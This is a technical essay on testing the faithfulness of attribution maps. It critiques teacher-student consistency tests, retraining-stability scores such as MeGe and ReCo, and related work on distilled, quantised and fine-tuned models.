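A relabelling test checks whether maps differ between two networks that rely on different parts of the input. Ding and Koehn instead ran a cross-model consistency test, which checks whether maps agree when two models supposedly decide in the same way. They compared language models, which predict the next word of a text, with smaller copies trained to imitate them. The test assumes that two models that give the same answers also reach them in the same way. This is certain for some specially built pairs of models, but doubtful when one model is trained to imitate the other.

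### Two models that certainly agree

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built a pair of networks that provably do the same thing. They added the same numbers $m$ to every input and changed the network's biases to compensate. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum of inputs. If a first-layer neuron has weights $w$ and bias $b$, its new bias is $b - w \cdot m$, and

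$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

Every neuron in the first layer therefore gives the same value as before, and so does every later layer. A linear model with weights (2, 1) and the shift (2, 0) shows the effect on the maps.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Bias | 0 | −4 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3) | (6, 3) |

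The gradient stays the same. Gradient times input ranks the second feature higher in the first model and the first feature higher in the second model, although both models do the same calculation.

A change of units can have this effect in practice. A model that takes a temperature in kelvins can behave exactly like one that takes it in degrees Celsius if their biases differ to make up for the shift between the scales. At 20 °C, gradient times input multiplies the same gradient by 293 in the first model and by 20 in the second.

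Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits. One network took pixels from 0 to 1 and the other took pixels from −1 to 0, and both classified 98.3% of the images correctly. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when its baseline was a black image, because the pixel value for black shifts with the data. In the worked example, the matching baseline for the second model is (2, 0), which gives scores of (2, 3) again.

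This remedy works only for some shifts. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a single number, the uniformly black baseline no longer shifted with the data, and the pattern appeared in the map. They also used a drawing of a cat to choose a shift that would produce the map they wanted. For gradient times input, if the gradient is $g$ and the desired map is $s$, the shift is $m_i = s_i/g_i - x_i$. In the example, a shift of (4, −3) gives the map (10, 0).

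Calling such maps false would be too harsh, because gradient times input measures a contribution relative to zero, and the shift changes what zero represents. But a user who doesn't know this will mistake an effect of the encoding for a fact about the model. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, since Guided Backpropagation passed even though its maps barely change when the model's weights are randomised.

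### From an exact copy to an imitation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In the standard version, which Haskins and Adams (2025) describe in *Distilled Circuits*, the class scores $z_i$ of both models first become probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where a higher temperature $T$ brings out the differences between unlikely answers. Training then reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's $q$:

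$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This expression does not depend on which words either model relied on, so its value is the same for a student that matches the teacher's probabilities by relying on different words.

The match is also only approximate. Functions that agree on every input have the same slope everywhere, but functions that agree only closely can have very different slopes. For example, the outputs of $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of $f$ is always 1, while the slope of $g$ ranges from −9 to 11. Correct gradient maps of these two models would therefore differ greatly.

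Integrated Gradients would do better here. With a baseline of zero, its score for the single feature equals the output, so the two models' scores would also be within 0.01 of each other. With several features, however, similar outputs guarantee only that the scores have a similar total, and the scores for individual features may still differ between the two models.

*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives examples of the same problem in image classifiers. A student and teacher may agree on a picture of a digit but disagree after a small change to it, or still agree but with very different confidence. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, so such a student's gradient map should differ from its teacher's.

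### Three language models and their students

Ding and Koehn trained three kinds of language model on Wikipedia articles. An LSTM processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. A QRNN is faster and does part of this work with convolutions. A Transformer can use all the earlier words directly when it processes each word. Ding and Koehn then used each model as a teacher to train a shallower student model.

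| | Layers | Parameters, millions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3 → 2 | 162 → 130 | 37.65 → 41.97 |
| QRNN | 4 → 3 | 154 → 135 | 32.12 → 36.54 |
| Transformer | 16 → 4 | 247 → 96 | 17.97 → 24.92 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The Transformer's student is much smaller than its teacher because of memory limits, and its perplexity is 39% higher. The LSTM student's perplexity is 11% higher than its teacher's.

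On two of the four datasets, the models had to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, and on the other two, whether the next pronoun should be masculine or feminine. One dataset of each kind contains natural text. PTB has 1,448 newspaper sentences, and CoNLL has 586 passages of up to several hundred words. The other two, Syneval and Winobias, contain sentences built from templates. A typical Winobias example begins "The bride examined the son for injuries because".

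A language model's choice of word depends on more than grammar. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" makes a plural verb likely, and "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". A map for "vote" should therefore highlight both. To separate the two influences, Ding and Koehn replaced each model's last layer with a probe, a linear layer that predicts only the grammatical tag, such as "plural". They trained only the probe.

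The probes complicate the comparison between teacher and student. The student learned to imitate the teacher's word predictions, but the maps explain the tags that each model's own probe predicts. Even if the student imitated the word predictions perfectly, the two probes might use different information from their models.

Ding and Koehn compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies and Integrated Gradients with 100 steps. They always multiply by the embedding to compute word scores, so even the "plain gradient" is a form of gradient times input. The result of Kindermans and colleagues therefore applies. In an LSTM, for example, shifting all the embeddings and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate would change the word scores but not the predictions.

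### What each test asks for

The model consistency test computes the Pearson correlation between the teacher's and the student's scores for the words of a sentence and averages it over the dataset. Ding and Koehn justify the test on the grounds that the student mimics the teacher as closely as possible, so it should make decisions in a similar way.

The input consistency test keeps the model the same and changes the sentence. For example, it compares the map for a sentence in which a nun buys a son a gift with the map for one in which a woman buys a boy a gift. The genders are the same in both, so the scores should follow the same pattern. The test needs sentences with matching structure, which Ding and Koehn had only in the two template datasets.

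The plausibility test is a localisation test for text. It replaces the box around an object in a picture with two sets of nouns, cues that agree with the correct tag and attractors that do not. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the verb should be singular, so "consultant" is the cue and "parents" is the attractor. If the model predicts "singular", a map passes when its highest-scoring cue scores higher than its highest-scoring attractor. If the model wrongly predicts "plural", the criterion is reversed, so "parents" must score higher.

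The reversal improves on tests that mark one region as right for every model. The LSTM's probe gave the wrong tag on 40% of the Syneval sentences, and the test also checks whether a map explains these mistakes. On Winobias the pronoun could refer to either person, so neither gender is more correct, and the model's own answer determines which noun should score higher.

The test still depends on an assumption about how models handle grammar. Ding and Koehn give an example sentence in which the subject, "fact", calls for a singular verb and another noun, "recovery", is also singular. A distilled Transformer predicted the right tag, and all three methods gave "recovery" the highest score. The model may have relied on "recovery", or all three methods may have been wrong. The test counts both nouns as cues, so the methods pass in either case.

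### The right noun and an unrelated map

The three tests gave very different results for the same methods. The table shows the Winobias results. The plausibility score is the share of sentences that passed. The other scores are average correlations, given first for maps that explain the tag "feminine" and then for maps that explain "masculine".

| Model and method | Plausibility | Input consistency | Model consistency |
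|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 0.403 | 0.447, 0.447 | 0.082, 0.082 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.984 | 0.560, 0.404 | 0.071, 0.138 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.881 | 0.735, 0.795 | 0.435, 0.252 |
| QRNN, gradient | 0.242 | 0.566, 0.566 | 0.212, 0.212 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.790 | 0.184, 0.239 | 0.063, 0.070 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.768 | 0.499, 0.622 | 0.303, 0.285 |
| Transformer, gradient | 0.781 | 0.545, 0.545 | 0.104, 0.104 |
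| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.994 | 0.775, 0.752 | 0.656, 0.581 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.806 | 0.542, 0.494 | 0.310, 0.291 |

The scripts that Ding and Koehn released compute maps for both tags on every sentence, which explains why the plain gradient gets the same figure twice. The probabilities of the two tags add up to one, so their gradient maps are the same size but have opposite signs. Reversing the signs in both the teacher's map and the student's leaves the correlation between them unchanged.

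SmoothGrad scores almost perfectly on plausibility for both the LSTM and the Transformer. On model consistency, it scores 0.656 and 0.581 for the Transformer but only 0.071 and 0.138 for the LSTM, close to what unrelated maps would get. The LSTM's consistency scores are higher on the other datasets, reaching 0.453 on Syneval, but the Transformer scores higher than the LSTM on all four.

Ding and Koehn also ran the plausibility test on the students. SmoothGrad passed on 94.8% of the Winobias sentences for the LSTM student and 98.4% for the teacher. Both maps therefore ranked the right noun first on at least 93% of the sentences, but the maps as a whole hardly correlate, so most of the disagreement is probably in the other words.

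Invented scores for four of the words show how this can happen.

| | bride | examined | son | because |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Student | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

If both models predict "feminine", both maps pass the plausibility test because "bride" scores higher than "son", but the correlation between the maps is −0.79. Two identical maps that put "son" first would have a correlation of 1 but fail the test. Ding and Koehn found real examples of both kinds of mismatch when they compared plausibility with input consistency, and they recommend trusting a map only if the method does well on both.

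That is a sensible precaution. A user could reasonably rely on the LSTM's SmoothGrad maps to judge which noun mattered more, but should be wary of drawing any conclusion about the verb from them. However, the low correlation does not establish that the method misrepresents the LSTM, because the teacher and student might really treat the verb differently.

### Why the student's map may rightly differ

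The test assumes that models making the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg had found throughout the literature. They mention Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to match another model's predictions while producing different attention maps. Under the assumption, this result discredits attention as an explanation. It could equally mean that the trained models had learned to reach the same predictions in another way.

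Ding and Koehn's results give further reasons to doubt the assumption that similar behaviour produces similar maps. If it were true, the students closest to their teachers should show the most agreement. The LSTM and its student differ much less in size and perplexity than the Transformer and its student, but the Transformer pair has the higher consistency when SmoothGrad is used. With Integrated Gradients, the LSTM pair has the higher consistency on most datasets. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but the choice of attribution method clearly matters more here than how well the student imitates its teacher.

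Some students' maps also scored better than their teachers'. With Integrated Gradients, the QRNN student passed the plausibility test on 98.1% of Syneval sentences and 97.4% of Winobias sentences, against 79.7% and 76.8% for its teacher. Its input consistency on Winobias was also higher, at 0.891 and 0.841 against the teacher's 0.499 and 0.622. Either the student relies more clearly on the nouns than the teacher does, or the method works better on a shallower network. In the first case, a faithful method should give the two models different maps. In the second, the student's maps are fairly accurate and the teacher's are not, and a user cannot tell from a single correlation between them which to trust.

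Ding and Koehn conclude that a method should be tested on the exact model a user wants to explain. They trained many smaller Transformers and found no stable pattern. On the newspaper sentences, for example, Integrated Gradients generally did better on deep models and SmoothGrad on shallow ones, but on the longer passages SmoothGrad did about equally well at every depth.

Two simple controls would have made the consistency figures easier to interpret. The first is how often each student predicts the same tag as its teacher, which Ding and Koehn do not report. With only two tags, unrelated models would agree about half the time. The second is comparing the large model's maps with those of a 4-layer Transformer that Ding and Koehn trained without a teacher. This Transformer was the same size as the student and reached a perplexity of 28.96. If its maps had agreed with the large model's as well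 as the student's did, imitation would not explain the agreement.

The test has another weakness, which better students would not fix. A method that ignored the model and scored words only by their position in the sentence would give the teacher and student identical maps, and so a perfect correlation of 1. It would also get 1 for input consistency whenever the two sentences had the same number of words. Such a method would fail the weight-randomisation test, in which the maps should change, and this is a good reason to use that kind of test alongside one in which they should stay the same.

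### Same answer, different words

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, made a similar objection to tests that change the input. They argue that when the attribution map changes but the prediction doesn't, the attribution method may still be right, because the model's reasoning may have changed too. A prediction has only a few possible values, so a model can reach the same one in many different ways.

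They built a two-part model to show this without relying on an attribution method. The first part selects a fifth of the words in a film review sentence, and the second classifies the sentence from those words alone. Anyone can then see which words reached the classifier. The model's accuracy was about 85.6%.

Ju and colleagues replaced some of the words with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the prediction the same but changed the selection as much as possible. They found a version that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the sentences when they changed 10% of the words, and for 50.5% when they changed 20%. They counted synonyms as the same word, so replacing a selected word did not by itself count as changing the selection.

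This is good evidence that a model can switch to entirely different words without changing its answer. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the experiment searched for the worst case, whereas Ding and Koehn swapped nouns in a template. The selected words are also not the only influence on the answer, since the first part of the model reads the whole sentence before selecting them. Still, the probes in Ding and Koehn's test also choose between two tags, so the same objection applies to them.

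Ju and colleagues include Kindermans and colleagues among the researchers who overlook this possibility. That seems unfair, because the shifted network does the same calculation as the original from the first layer onwards. The objection applies only when equal output is the only evidence that two models reason alike. As partial remedies, Ju and colleagues suggest testing on models that are harder to disturb and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both would also help in tests that compare teacher and student models.

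### Measuring how alike the models are

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, had already rejected the idea that similar predictions mean similar reasons. Their rationale consistency test looks inside the models instead. For each text $x_i$, it measures how far apart two models' activations $a$ are, and how far apart their maps $e$ are, and then computes a rank correlation over the texts:

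$$\rho = \mathrm{Spearman}\Big(D\big(a_1(x_i), a_2(x_i)\big),\; D\big(e_1(x_i), e_2(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

A faithful method should give similar maps on texts where the two models work similarly, and different maps where they work differently. The test therefore doesn't require the models to reach their predictions in the same way. A method that ignores the model gets no credit, because it produces the same map for both models, so the distance between the maps is always zero and can't vary with how differently the models work.

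Atanasova and colleagues used a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and the Transformer BERT. They trained five copies of each model from different random starting weights, and added five untrained ones so that some pairs would differ widely. The table gives results for e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LIME hides random words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output.

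| Method | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.790 | 0.700 | 0.519 |
| Gradient, length | 0.819 | 0.662 | 0.297 |
| Guided Backpropagation, length | 0.819 | 0.663 | 0.297 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.816 | 0.664 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.136 | 0.026 | −0.102 |
| Random scores | −0.003 | 0.004 | −0.004 |

"Length" and "average" are two ways to combine the scores for a word's embedding into one score. The length is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the average is their mean. On BERT, Guided Backpropagation gives the same result as the gradient because it changes only how signals pass through ReLU units, which BERT doesn't use.

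Averaging gradient times input does badly in this test. It gives the same word score that Ding and Koehn used for the plain gradient, apart from a constant factor. But they had a good reason to avoid lengths, because a length has no sign and so can't show that a word counts against a tag. When they scored words by the length of the gradient, SmoothGrad's plausibility for the LSTM on Winobias fell from 0.984 to 0.625. Which word score is better therefore depends on the test.

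A correlation in this test means little without a random baseline for comparison. On film reviews, random scores had a correlation of 0.426 with the CNN, higher than the 0.331 for averaged gradient times input. In every other setting, the correlation for random scores was within 0.04 of zero. The high value on film reviews may be due to their length, which averages 835 words and varies a lot. If both distances depend on the number of words, they will rise and fall together whatever the map contains.

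Activations are also an imperfect guide to reasoning. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 0 in one model. A second model could have the same neurons in the opposite order, with their outgoing connections swapped to match, and compute exactly the same function. The two models would look completely different if compared neuron by neuron. Averaging over the neurons first removes this problem, but activations of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 1 and 0 and may mean something else. Atanasova and colleagues average over layers and neurons, so their distance is a coarse summary.

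If the correlation combines pairs that include untrained models with pairs that don't, a method can score well just by giving untrained models different maps from trained ones, which the weight-randomisation test already measures.

### What distillation does to a language model

More recent studies have directly examined whether a student works like its teacher. Most use GPT-2, a 12-layer Transformer, and its six-layer distilled copy, DistilGPT-2. Researchers look for circuits, small groups of components that carry out a particular task, by replacing a component's activations and recording whether the model can still do the task.

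Haskins and Adams studied how the two models continue a sequence of numbers scattered through a text. The student relied more heavily on fewer components and combined several functions in one component. A component in the teacher that attends back to repeated elements had no counterpart in the student. The teacher was also more confident, typically making the right number about 450 times as likely as the last one in the sequence, compared with about 40 times for the student. Haskins and Adams saw similar reorganisation in BERT and in a much larger Llama model.

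Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the same two models on two other tasks, with opposite results. In the first, a sentence describes Mary and John going to a shop and John giving something to someone, and the model should complete it with "Mary". GPT-2 favoured the right name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%. The second figure is clearly below the 50% expected by chance, so DistilGPT-2 systematically favoured the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that DistilGPT-2 may favour the name that appears more often. Of the 24 components in GPT-2's circuit, 19 are in layers that DistilGPT-2 doesn't have.

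In the second task, a sentence gives the year something began, and the model must complete the year it ended so that the end year is later. DistilGPT-2 did almost as well as GPT-2, with an accuracy of 87.3% against 94.0%. A component in GPT-2's tenth layer compares the years. In DistilGPT-2, a component in the fifth layer does this, and the pattern of words it attends to has an average correlation of 0.945 with that of the GPT-2 component.

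A consistency test should give different results on the two tasks. Attribution maps show which words mattered, not the layer in which a model used them, so the maps can reasonably be expected to agree when the comparison of years moves to an earlier layer. On the task with two names, the teacher and student prefer different answers, so faithful maps should differ too.

The second situation closely resembles Ding and Koehn's test, in which a model also has to choose between two nouns. It shows that a student can imitate its teacher well enough to write fluent text and still fail to imitate it on the one task a researcher has picked. Perplexity doesn't reveal this failure, and neither does a general comparison of activations. On ordinary stories, the activations of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 had an average similarity of 0.921 out of 1, using a measure that isn't affected by the order of the neurons.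 A researcher would have to compare the models' answers on the task itself before comparing their maps. The second situation doesn't prove that Ding and Koehn's students decided differently from their teachers, and it isn't a case of equal answers with different reasons, because the answers differ.

### Blaming the student

Other researchers have observed the same disagreement between maps and drawn the opposite conclusion. In *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) found that teachers' and students' explanations often don't match, and treated this as a fault in distillation. To correct it, they train the student to reproduce the teacher's explanations as well as its predictions. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) does something similar for image classifiers by rewarding the student for Grad-CAM maps that resemble the teacher's.

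These studies assume the attribution method is reliable and use it to judge the student, the reverse of Ding and Koehn's approach. A low correlation alone doesn't show whether the method or the student is at fault. Testing Grad-CAM on a student from *Good Teachers Explain* would also be circular, because training had already forced the student's maps to agree with the teacher's.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), a student model receives the teacher's attribution map along with the sentence to translate. The map is scored by how closely the student's translation matches the teacher's, so the test doesn't compare the two models' maps. Maps taken from the teacher's attention weights helped most, Integrated Gradients came next among the methods discussed here, and gradient times input helped less than the plain gradient. A map that didn't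 depend on the teacher would be of little use to the student, so it can't score well on this test. However, the student receives the maps through its own attention mechanism, which probably gives attention-based maps an advantage.

### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Quantisation produces a much closer copy than distillation does, because it keeps the architecture and rounds each weight to one of a few values (16 in a 4-bit copy). There is therefore more reason to expect a quantised copy to have the same attribution map as the original. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the maps of image classifiers before and after quantisation and found that the agreement depends heavily on the network. With LIME, the correlation for 4-bit copies was 0.984 for DenseNet-161, 0.831 for VGG-19, 0.556 for ResNet-18 and 0.283 for MobileNet-V2.

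For the same two versions of MobileNet-V2, Grad-CAM gave a correlation of 0.748. The network changed by the same amount in both comparisons, so the gap between LIME's 0.283 and Grad-CAM's 0.748 must come from the methods. LIME depends on random samples and Grad-CAM produces coarse, smooth maps, and either property could explain part of the gap. Neither figure directly measures how much the basis for the network's predictions changed.

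*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) evaluates each copy separately. It prompted full-precision and quantised versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 language models to list the words that mattered to their own answers, and measured how faithful those lists were. Faithfulness fell on average after quantisation, and fell more in the smaller models. This design works without assuming that the copy and the original produce their answers for the same reasons. But the models generate these lists as text, which may have little to do with scores computed from their gradients.

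Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new material to change how it behaves, so researchers mostly use attribution to find out what changed. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) compares the word scores of models fine-tuned in three ways on building regulations, and treats high similarity as a sign that the models focus on the same words. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) subtracts the original model's Integrated Gradients map from that of the fine-tuned model. In its example, "headache" had the highest score after fine-tuning, but the score for "mild" had risen the most. The result was the same for three separately fine-tuned copies, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training.

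*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a case in which attribution scores should change. It tests methods that score passages in a prompt by how much they contributed to a language model's answer. A fine-tuned model may have already learned the answer and so rely less on the prompt. After fine-tuning, scores fell for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which use the probability of the answer, but hardly changed for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal activations.

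The paper treats the lower scores as a lack of consistency. But if the fine-tuned model does depend less on the prompt, a faithful score should fall. TokenShapley's stability would then be the more worrying result, even though a consistency test would rank TokenShapley first.

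## Retraining on different parts of the data: Fel and colleagues, 2022

A distilled student usually differs from its teacher in size, which can itself make their maps differ. Training the same kind of network several times on slightly different data avoids this problem. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020; final version 2022) trained five networks this way in *How Good is your Explanation?* and proposed two scores for comparing the networks' maps. They assume that the maps should agree when two networks both classify an image correctly and differ when only one does.

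### Five networks, each missing a fifth of the data

The experimenter splits the data at random into five equal parts and trains five networks, leaving out a different part each time. Any two networks therefore share three quarters of their training images. The networks must also have similar accuracy, which in these experiments meant within a few percentage points of each other.

For each image, exactly one of the five networks was trained without it. Fel and colleagues compare that network's map of the image with the maps from the other four, which gives four distances per image. They leave out comparisons between two networks that both trained on the image, since their maps might be similar only because both networks had overfitted to it.

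The distance between two maps is one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. It is 0 for maps that order the pixels identically and 1 for unrelated maps.

The idea comes from algorithmic stability, which in learning theory describes how much a learned function changes when one example is removed from its training set. Testing this directly would require training a new network for every image removed, so Fel and colleagues remove a fifth of the data at a time. They always compare maps of the same image, because maps of two different pandas could differ just because the pandas are in different parts of the picture, even if the network used the same feature in both.

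A network that recognises pandas by the black fur around their eyes has learned this from many pictures, so removing some of them from its training data should make little difference. Two networks trained on different parts of the data should therefore have similar attribution maps when both recognise a panda. Fel and colleagues argue that the maps should differ if one network is right and the other wrong, because the same explanation cannot account for two contradictory answers.

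The second expectation is weaker than it sounds, because a map shows where the evidence is but not how the network interprets it. Two networks might both rely on an animal's ears, but one might classify them as a cat's and the other as a dog's. Faithful maps for the two networks would then be nearly the same. Fel and colleagues themselves point out that the same pixels can drive decisions through different visual features.

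Taking the absolute value adds a smaller problem. With only two classes, the map for one class can be the map for the other with every sign reversed. The distance between two such maps would be 0, as if the explanations for opposite answers were the same. This matters less with ten or more classes, as in Fel and colleagues' data.

### Two scores from two sets of distances

Let $A$ be the set of distances for pairs in which both networks are right, and $D$ the set for pairs in which only one is. Fel and colleagues discard pairs in which both are wrong. Mean generalizability (MeGe) uses only the first set:

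$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\delta\in A}\delta}$$

It equals 1 if the maps always agree, so an edge detector would get a perfect score.

Relative consistency (ReCo) measures how well a threshold $\gamma$ separates the two sets, with small distances expected in $A$ and large ones in $D$:

$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\; P(\gamma) + N(\gamma) - 1$$

$$P(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta\in A:\delta\le\gamma\}|}{|\{\delta\in A\cup D:\delta\le\gamma\}|}, \qquad N(\gamma) = \frac{|\{\delta\in D:\delta>\gamma\}|}{|\{\delta\in A\cup D:\delta>\gamma\}|}$$

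Suppose the distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the agreeing pairs and 0.35, 0.6 and 0.7 for the disagreeing ones. The average in $A$ is 0.3, so MeGe is 1/1.3, or 0.77. With a threshold of 0.3, both distances at or below it come from agreeing pairs, so $P$ is 1. Three of the four distances above it come from disagreeing pairs, so $N$ is 0.75. ReCo is therefore 0.75, and no other threshold gives a higher value.

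The paper calls $P$ the true positive rate, but $P$ is precision. It divides by the number of distances below the threshold, whereas a true positive rate would divide by the number of agreeing pairs. With the actual rates, the best result in the example would be 0.67.

Fel and colleagues say that these rates make ReCo independent of the networks' accuracy. That would hold for true rates, but precision depends on how many pairs are in each set, and more accurate networks produce more agreeing pairs. A single pair can even determine the score. Suppose there are 80 agreeing pairs and 20 disagreeing ones, and the largest distance comes from a disagreeing pair. A threshold just below that distance gives $N = 1$ and $P = 80/99$, so ReCo is at least 80/99, or about 0.81, however mixed the other distances are. True rates would give 0.05 at the same threshold.

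The published scores don't quite fit the printed definitions either. The distance can't exceed 1, so MeGe can't be below 0.5, yet SmoothGrad has a MeGe of 0.36 on ImageNet. The calculation must have differed from the description. The scores are still useful for rough comparisons between methods and networks, but they shouldn't be converted back into correlations.

### Shuffling some of the labels

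Fel and colleagues checked both scores by making the networks worse on purpose. They trained some networks with 5%, 10% or 30% of the labels wrong. This is much milder than shuffling every label, because the network can still learn most of the rule. For others, they added random noise to the weights of 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers. The check involved 175 networks across four image collections.

They tested seven attribution methods and a control that returned random scores. Five of the methods were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The sixth was Grad-CAM++, which weights Grad-CAM's grids differently. The seventh, RISE, needs no access to the inside of the network. It covers the image with many random masks $m_k$, records the class score for each masked image, and averages the masks with these scores as weights:

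$$M = \frac{1}{n\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{k=1}^{n} S(x\odot m_k)\,m_k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each pixel by the mask's value there, and $\mathbb{E}[m]$ corrects for how much of the image the masks leave visible on average. A pixel gets a high score if the class score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Fel and colleagues used 4,000 masks for ImageNet and 1,000 for the smaller images.

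MeGe and ReCo both fell for all seven methods as the damage increased. Some methods, such as Grad-CAM and RISE, were more sensitive to the damage than others.

A fidelity score, by contrast, hardly changed on ImageNet even when the networks were badly damaged. To compute it, the experimenter repeatedly sets a random 15% of the image to zero and records how far the class score drops. The fidelity score is the correlation between these drops and the total attribution of the pixels set to zero.

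Fel and colleagues conclude that fidelity is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can faithfully describe a network that relies on odd features of individual pictures. That is a fair point about whether to trust a network, but the flat fidelity score is arguably better for judging an attribution method, because a good method should describe a bad network as accurately as a good one. Networks trained on wrong labels have to memorise some of their images, and each network memorises different ones. Faithful maps should then differ more between networks, so MeGe would fall even if the method worked perfectly.

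### The same method on two kinds of network

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Fel and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with a 1-Lipschitz network. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

$$|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le |x_1 - x_2|$$

The slope of such a function can't exceed 1 in size, which rules out the steep gradients that ordinary networks can have. The table shows the results, but it gives fidelity and MeGe only for ResNet-18.

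| Method | Fidelity | MeGe | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

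Integrated Gradients has a slightly higher MeGe than RISE despite its very low fidelity. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the method's multiplication by the input, which makes maps of the same picture alike regardless of the network's behaviour.

SmoothGrad's ReCo rises from 0.15 on ResNet-18, far behind Grad-CAM, to 0.90 on the 1-Lipschitz network, where SmoothGrad ranks first. The method's formula is the same in both cases, so ReCo measures the network and the attribution method together, and a low score alone doesn't show which is responsible. Fel and colleagues welcome this because they want to find better attribution methods and also networks that are easier to explain. But someone ranking attribution methods would get a different order for each network.

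The Lipschitz constraint may not be the whole cause. The 1-Lipschitz network has only three convolutional layers, far fewer than ResNet-18, and it shrinks its grids by averaging. A shallow network of the same design without the constraint would have been a useful control. Accuracy is unlikely to be the cause, because both kinds of network classified about 78% of the images correctly.

Other work on 1-Lipschitz networks suggests that the constraint matters. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022) finds that these networks' gradient maps have little noise and concentrate on the essential parts of a picture when the networks are trained with a particular loss function. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that a 1-Lipschitz network's error on its training data approaches its error on new data as the training set grows, which is not guaranteed for ordinary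 networks. This makes it plausible that 1-Lipschitz networks trained on different parts of the data resemble each other more, although two networks can have the same error and still use different features.

### Equally accurate models that use different features

MeGe is based on the assumption that two networks that classify an image correctly do so for the same reason, which is not true of the cow and grass networks described earlier. It can even give a high score to a method that misses such a difference. Suppose two features always have the same value, and one linear model uses only the first and another only the second, each with a weight of 1. The correct gradient maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a method that returned (½, ½) for both models would get a perfect MeGe score even though both maps were wrong.

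Many different models can be equally good, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, a name Leo Breiman introduced to the field in 2001. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes one arbitrary model from such a set.

Linear models provide the clearest evidence that this happens with real data, because anyone can read their weights. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models differed in their regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, and in which patients they were trained on. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strong and weak regularisation, but the most important genes were different. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of 100 divisions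 of the data for strongly regularised models, and in none for weakly regularised models. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly regularised models and in 87 for weakly regularised models. The choice of attribution method can't explain such a consistent difference in models this simple.

Bensmail also reconstructed a published study's procedure for finding marker genes and refitted its model to 20 resamples of the patients, which is close to Fel and colleagues' design. Averaging the 20 explanations produced a list of 50 genes. No refitted model had more than 23 of them in its own list, and no gene appeared in all 20 models' lists. The disagreement remained when Bensmail computed all the explanations on the same patients, so it came from the models.

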